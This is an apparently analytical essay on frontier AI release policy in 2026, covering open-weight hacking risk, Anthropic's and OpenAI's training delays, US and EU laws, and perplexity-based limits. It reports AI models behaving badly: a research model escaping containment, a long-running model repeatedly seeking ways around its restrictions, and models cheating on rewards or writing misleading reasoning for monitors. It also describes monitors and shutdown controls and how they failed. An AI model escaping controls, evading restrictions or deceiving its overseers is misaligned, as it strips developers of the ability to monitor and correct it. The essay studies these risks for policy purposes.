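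The best evidence of a specific danger from open-weight models is an experiment with Firefox security fixes. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, so anyone can study it in the meantime. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes and got working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to lure people to a prepared website. That is a real obstacle, but criminals have been getting past it for decades, whereas turning a fix into an attack used to take an expert. Mozilla can respond by shortening the interval between fix and update, but Z.ai can't block such requests when people run their own copies of the model.

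### What defenders and researchers gain

The Hugging Face investigation is the clearest example of the benefits of open weights. The company had been breached and needed help immediately, but the closed models' safeguards couldn't distinguish its requests from an attacker's. Vetting would have solved this only for organisations that had applied beforehand. A defender can also run an open model on its own machines, without sending evidence from a breach or a hospital's source code to another company.

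Open weights also protect users from other people's decisions. In June, Anthropic's customers everywhere lost access to Fable 5 because of one American official's letter. Nobody can take GLM-5.3 away like that from a bank in Brazil that has its own copy. Kapoor and colleagues argue more broadly that the developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable behaviour, and that when many products rely on the same model, they may all fail in the same way.

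Open weights also help safety research. Some of AISI's work on how models operate internally needs access to weights, and the results stay reproducible because no provider can change or retire the model. Kapoor and colleagues add that some studies need more than the weights. Tracing the source of a bias, for example, requires the training data, which most developers of open-weight models do not release.

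The savings are large. In AISI's tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. On short tasks that both models solved reliably, the costs were $15.17 and $6.12. A volunteer checking a small project might be able to afford only the cheaper model. Attackers would save money too. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so neither a volunteer nor a petty criminal is likely to run it at home. Both would have to rent computing power or pay a hosting company, which at least gives the host a chance to notice abuse.

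These benefits are strong enough that a general ban on open weights would be a mistake, but they don't apply equally to every ability. Hugging Face needed help analysing an attack, and most defenders want to find and repair flaws. The case for giving everyone an unmonitored tool that takes over a network for $42 is much weaker, but developers don't yet know how to publish the useful abilities without also publishing that one.

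### Washington and Beijing

American policy on open models has been inconsistent. The White House's August framework for testing frontier models exempts them, but Axios reported that month that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and explain that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs consider this a security risk that would take years to undo. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to promote American open models instead.

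Their proposals address dependence on a rival country, which is a reasonable worry. They would do nothing about misuse, since a criminal can download Kimi K3.1 Pro whether or not a federal contractor may use it. More American open models would add to the risk of misuse if they were good enough at hacking, but so far they aren't the main concern. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, pitching it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Raschka puts it about six months behind the best closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi. A comparison with Kimi would probably show little marginal risk from Ergo, or from Large 4, the trillion-parameter model whose weights the French company Mistral published in late October. But these small risks can add up when each developer makes such a comparison in turn.

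On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including certain models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. By contrast, the US order against Anthropic in June cut off foreigners who only used a hosted model. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

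The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simplified licences for other open-source exports. The exemption is sensible, because a licence can't recall a model that is already public, such as GLM-5.3, but it also gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final. How the simplified licence would work matters more. If officials only record the application, Chinese companies will go on publishing as they do now. If officials test a model's hacking ability first, China would have a check before release, the only point where it can still affect an open-weight model, and attackers everywhere might have to wait longer for the next model.

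## Models kept inside the companies

The estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by three to seven months count only the closed models that people outside the companies can use. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also had stronger models that only their own staff could use. The companies were holding some of these back until they had better safeguards, and they never planned to sell others.

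In August, Anthropic described an internal model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that it was noticeably better than earlier models at many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. A company can therefore keep a model private without having judged it too dangerous to release.

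### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also disclosed limits on releasing new models and on staff use of one of them. Some news reports described these measures as a single release delay.

| What Anthropic held back | Why | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | To improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights | January 2027 instead of November 2026, or later |
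| Full staff use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | While that work continued |
| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers against misuse weren't good enough | Until the classifiers improve |

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January and moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

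*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause in general releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) gives a more specific cause, quoting Amodei as saying that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei added that Anthropic could extend its delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This condition probably refers to pretraining. He didn't say what would satisfy the company, so outsiders can't predict the decision or check it afterwards. Anthropic was equally unspecific in April, when it restricted Mythos Preview until it had better safeguards.

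Postponing pretraining gives more protection than limiting release, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist yet. But Anthropic's staff still had access to the models the company had already trained. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), the company therefore introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. It also gave outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, "employee-like access" to its models.

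*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced these steps, calls a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei hopes that careful practices at a leading company will push competitors to copy them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and so encourages others to race too. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the safety standard Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". The delay, which came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, is some evidence that the company will give up time for safety. But six weeks is short enough that Anthropic may lose little of its lead.

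### OpenAI's September pause and its three stages

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August. On 20 September one of its research models got around the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

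OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. It abandoned the training run that had produced the escape and planned to start again with better alignment. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

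OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out the rules that followed. A model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage, according to a summary by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026), *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet | Containment and monitoring |
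| Staff use | The internet, the company's messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' tasks and tools | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of suspicious users |

OpenAI considers moving a model from research to staff use a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Staff then use the model with the same classifiers against hacking and biological misuse that would apply to public users.

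For research work, a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a large improvement, but it helps only if someone gives the order promptly or the automatic trigger works. In September, a person knew about the alarm within about 18 minutes, but the model kept running for hours. OpenAI says its monitoring now stops a job automatically if a model reaches the internet.

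The three-stage plan also leaves a gap for models that OpenAI never releases. It schedules outside testing of OpenAI's most capable models, and the publication of a system card, for the release stage. A model that only staff use could therefore have access to OpenAI's source code for months without outside testing or a system card. As under the Preparedness Framework, nobody outside OpenAI has to approve decisions about internal use.

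### Employees who doubt that some models can be released

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. Readers can't tell how many of the sources' colleagues share this view or which models the sources meant.

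The sources said that the models were hard, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, mainly for two reasons. More capable models find more ways to earn rewards by cheating during reinforcement learning, and the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

OpenAI's publications support part of this account. The company had reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and it wrote in November that alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm during research. Neither statement shows that a safe release is impossible. Some of Mills's sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

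Another proposal was to use future models only inside the companies. Outsiders might still benefit through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. The proposal would make sense if the main danger were malicious customers, but if a model deceives the people monitoring it, giving it to the staff who build its successors is also dangerous. The sources' evidence about control supports limiting training and internal use more strongly than it supports keeping finished models private.

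An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety anyway.

### Why withholding a model leaves much of the risk

The earlier expression for expected harm counted only people who misuse a model they have been given. For a model kept inside a company, it needs two more terms:

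expected harm = N × p × D + A + T − S

A is the expected harm from the model's own unauthorised actions, and T is the expected harm from somebody stealing it. Keeping the model private reduces N to a few employees whom the company knows, but it does much less to reduce A and T. It also lowers S, the harm that defenders prevent, because outside defenders can't use the model.

Models can cause harm without being released. The main model involved in the Hugging Face breach in July was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so even a complete ban on releasing it wouldn't have prevented the break-in. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which analyzes the company's own models, claims that for most kinds of misalignment it considers, catastrophic harm is more likely to come from internal use than from external use. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't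 intend.

Limited staff use can at least reveal such problems before customers encounter them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reviews whole series of actions, since each can look harmless by itself. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. This was a sensible use of staged release within a company, but OpenAI's employees and systems bore the risk of the first stage.

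A private model can also speed up the development of the next one. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 to write code and generate data, and that code or data could pass mistakes or unwanted behaviors on to later models. The 14-day wait gives the company time to notice obvious problems, but probably not those that appear only after months of work.

Faster development also widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. Suppose a company releases each model six months after its staff start using it. Customers are one generation behind if the company builds a new generation every six months, but two behind if AI shortens development to three months. Lawmakers, outside researchers and people defending hospital networks would be preparing for models much weaker than those already in use inside the company. Meanwhile, the company could use the better model to compete with its own customers.

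If a withheld model were stolen, the benefits of withholding it would be lost all at once, and a model known to be far ahead of anything on sale would be an especially attractive target. Anthropic's 2025 security standard did not cover state hackers who specifically targeted the company. Anthropic postponed pretraining for two reasons, one of which was to protect the weights better, so it evidently considered theft a real risk.

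### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can assess an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Anthropic let METR assess the misalignment section of its August report, which centres on Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause great harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere would probably have shown up in its tests. If a model is misaligned in some situations anyway, the company expects monitoring and other controls to prevent most catastrophes.

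METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low as of July. It based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

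METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm becomes less safe as it improves. According to Axios, Anthropic also conceded in the August report that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in its models' capabilities. So the main reason for believing the risk was low depended on capabilities the company was finding harder to measure. The review also appeared three months after the date it assessed, by which time staff may already have been using a stronger model.

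METR saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to remove them, since describing a gap in monitoring can help someone exploit it. But anyone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. The embedded evaluators could reduce this problem if they can see new models early and publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

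### Public proofs from private models

Developers can keep a model private and still publish what it produces, as they did with several mathematical results in 2026. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. According to Mills, an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

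OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows how much outsiders can check. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that these equations can "blow up" under a smooth outside force, meaning that the speeds they predict become infinite. The proof is written in a formal language, so a program can confirm that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Mathematicians can therefore know that the proof is correct without trusting OpenAI or understanding the model, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement means what OpenAI says it means.

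Mathematicians outside OpenAI can't tell from the proof how hard it was to find. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. OpenAI used a larger set-up than it offers to the public. Without access to that set-up, other mathematicians can't repeat the search, count the failed attempts or find out how much a success usually costs.

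Credit for the proof is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. The proof is valid either way. An independent reviewer would need the training data, the agents' instructions and records of their work to judge the dispute.

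If OpenAI published the model as well as the proof, other groups could run it on problems that OpenAI hadn't chosen and test what else it could do. They could also misuse the model, for example for hacking, whereas a proof about fluids is no use for that. Publishing the result and withholding the model is therefore a reasonable compromise for mathematics, where people can check a proof without the model. It works badly for claims about safety. The long-running model to which OpenAI paused staff access had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Mathematicians could check the disproof line by line, but nothing in it showed that the model would try to get around its restrictions.

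## Laws and proposals that could stop a release

Anthropic and OpenAI did not need outside approval for what they did with their unreleased models. Legislators in Europe and the United States have tried to make developers explain their decisions about such models, and some want governments to be able to overrule those decisions. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act was the only European or American law written for frontier models that let a government take a model off the market. The US government had to rely on export law to restrict Fable 5 in June.

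### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are models that could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer must test the model, including by trying to break its safeguards, and then assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025 and apply to open-weight models too.

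A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories define levels of risk in four fields: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a margin for error. They normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.

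As under the companies' own safety frameworks, the developer sets the limit and judges whether its model is below it. But a regulator can now read the reasoning and punish a developer that ignores its own conclusions.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission doesn't approve models in advance, but since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work better on hosted models than on open-weight ones, because a recall wouldn't reach copies that people had already downloaded. The Act mostly covers models that a company puts on the market, so the Commission has much less control over models that only the company's staff use.

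### Disclosure laws in three American states

The Trump administration has focused on winning the AI race and removing rules it considers burdensome, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states have continued to pass AI laws. Three states now have laws for frontier developers.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. It must also send California summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, a risk the EU's rules mostly don't cover. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

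SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but it doesn't let the state block a model. If a framework forbids releasing a model without certain safeguards, the developer is legally bound by that rule. The developer can still change the rule if it publishes the new version and explains why. This is a real limitation, since Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026.

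New York's legislature originally went further with the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court.

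The enacted law dropped this ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban.

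Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 to check what they disclose. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

| Law | In force | Who decides whether to release a model | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | The developer | Fine the developer; restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
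| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | Require disclosure; fine the developer for breaking the law or its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer | Require disclosure; fine the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | The developer | Require disclosure and, from 2028, annual audits |

The fines also differ greatly in size. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 3% of revenue, while a $1 million fine is 0.002%. The smaller fine would have little effect on a company's decision about whether to delay its main product, though the company might worry about the publicity.

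Disclosure also depends on what counts as an incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the California and New York laws with an early federal draft, notes that their definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. Other near misses might therefore go unreported, even though they could warn a regulator before anyone is hurt.

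### Three bills in Congress

The first of the three main federal bills, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with several colleagues on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill is built around documentation, audits and incident reports, and a developer's duties depend on its size. The bill was meant to replace differing state laws with uniform national standards.

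Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | On what basis a model can be released | Other powers |
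|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | – |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government must approve an advanced model before release | – |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | Liability, limits on growth in capabilities, emergency orders to halt |

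The MONITOR Act would turn the review that OpenAI went through with GPT-5.6 into a formal licence. If the law set out the criteria and gave developers a way to appeal, it would fix much of what went wrong in June. But a release licence wouldn't control what a company does with a model before releasing it.

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before a developer's own staff use them, as well as before release. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The commerce secretary could stop a dangerous release, and the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, could limit how fast a company's models become more capable or how much the company puts into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

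Any of these powers would depend on having enough competent testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier proposal, points out that mandatory testing before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It also suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach if Congress pays for the staff.

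Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. A company that builds a new generation of models every six months could release three before the ordinary rules applied. Congress had passed none of the three bills by early December.

The White House has meanwhile relied on cooperation. On 29 September, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord there, agreeing to police themselves. The White House task force on superintelligence, the SI Force, later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

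### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments need the power to stop or discourage the release of models with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. In November 2026, in the essay that announced Anthropic's own delay, Amodei went further by outlining a law that would also cover training and internal use. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh (2026) summarises its five parts in *AI*.

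- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally, and again at release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block a release or further internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
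- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which build still better ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but has committed Anthropic to only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days. A 14-day wait leaves the newest model 106 days to help build its successor, so it slows the cycle only slightly, while a 90-day wait leaves 30. Anthropic and its competitors would both lose more time under the law, which is presumably why Amodei wants it to apply to everyone.

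Johnson reports that Amodei considered slowing frontier AI development by either limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or blocking models whose safeguards haven't kept up. Amodei prefers the second option because it gives companies a reason to improve the safeguards. A limit on computing power would apply equally to careful and careless developers.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger rules in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm caused by their lack of reasonable care. That matters because testers will miss problems, and a company that couldn't be sued after passing the official tests would have less reason to look for what they missed.

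The outline does not specify how much hacking ability is too much or what counts as a matching improvement in safety. Words such as "many" and "hardened" in OpenAI's Critical threshold show how much even a written threshold can leave to judgement. Amodei would have a regulator or licensed tester make such judgements instead of the company selling the model.

### Limits set by perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would rely more on a number. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), a short commentary of the same title, gives the essay's two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of text prediction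 on which GPT-2 scored 8.6 in one test.

To calculate it, researchers give a model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. For n fragments,

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the correct next fragment a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was that of a choice among four equally likely options. A better model that gives the correct fragment a probability of 1/2 every time has a perplexity of 2.

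In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in predicting text is the best guide to overall progress in AI, because most AI methods draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code and reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next fragment rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model, and would be about 50% in the range OpenAI is watching for.

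Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability, and loss is now falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A company's loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the 2026 rate. Regulators who agreed on a limit of 0.70 would then have little time to decide which safeguards to require.

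A limit on loss would apply much earlier than a test before release, because developers can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before the model is trained to act as an assistant or anyone has used it. A company could then stop before it had a dangerous model to guard. But loss, like a benchmark score, doesn't measure expected harm, so OpenAI's limits would still require separate tests of the safeguards.

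### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces several of Kaplan's comparisons between OpenAI models' loss and their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability.

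| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Outsiders can't easily check the exact scores because the index is Anthropic's own, but OpenAI accepts that step-by-step reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

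Developers can also manipulate loss by changing how they organise training or format the test, a point oaoage attributes to Kaplan. For example, a company close to the limit might move some material from pretraining to a later stage, after it has measured the loss, and the finished model would contain just as much knowledge.

Kaplan's most worrying objection is that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could keep improving their models without lowering the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". The concern is plausible because the employees who doubted that their companies' strongest models were safe to release gave cheating during reinforcement learning as one of their reasons.

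Companies' scores aren't comparable either, because each company tests its models on its own code. Kaplan thinks people can compare only how fast the curves fall. A shared test would solve this only if an outside body kept the text secret, since companies could otherwise train on it. The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's reply proposes evaluators inside the companies. Kaplan would also track overall ability, skill at evading monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

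These objections are enough to reject a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI hadn't quite proposed that. Kaplan himself says Pachocki wanted limits based on "loss and other measurements". Loss would work best as an early warning, because it can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, as Kaplan agrees. A company could commit to outside testing whenever a model's loss falls below an agreed level, and to continuing only if the model passes.

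### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan an obvious case of this. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

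A fixed compliance cost would weigh more heavily on smaller companies, which partly supports his argument. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of a company's revenue at $50 billion and 20% at $100 million. But Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and the main duties in the state laws start at $500 million in revenue. A firm that adapts a small model to handle insurance claims would fall outside them. The waiting period would also burden the leading companies most, because it would apply only to models significantly better than those before them.

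VandeHei and Allen also reply that small models can be dangerous, especially if people can download and alter them. This is true, but it doesn't fit well with their first reply. Exempting small developers addresses Sacks's objection but may leave out a dangerous open-weight model, while covering them creates the costs he objects to. A threshold based on what a model can do would work better than one based on revenue, since most custom models built for businesses would pass a short test and need nothing more.

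Some critics who favour regulation distrust its sponsors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big companies don't need to capture these regulations because the companies originated them.

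In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published before the November proposal, Amodei (2026) had already said that Anthropic advocates regulation even when this gets it accused of capture. Support for binding rules also extends beyond the companies. In September, a coalition of consumer and AI safety groups asked the Senate for mandatory standards written by the government, arguing that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own.

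The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly supported giving the government power to block both releases and training. Lawmakers can judge Anthropic's sincerity by which position its lobbyists defend once a bill reaches a vote.
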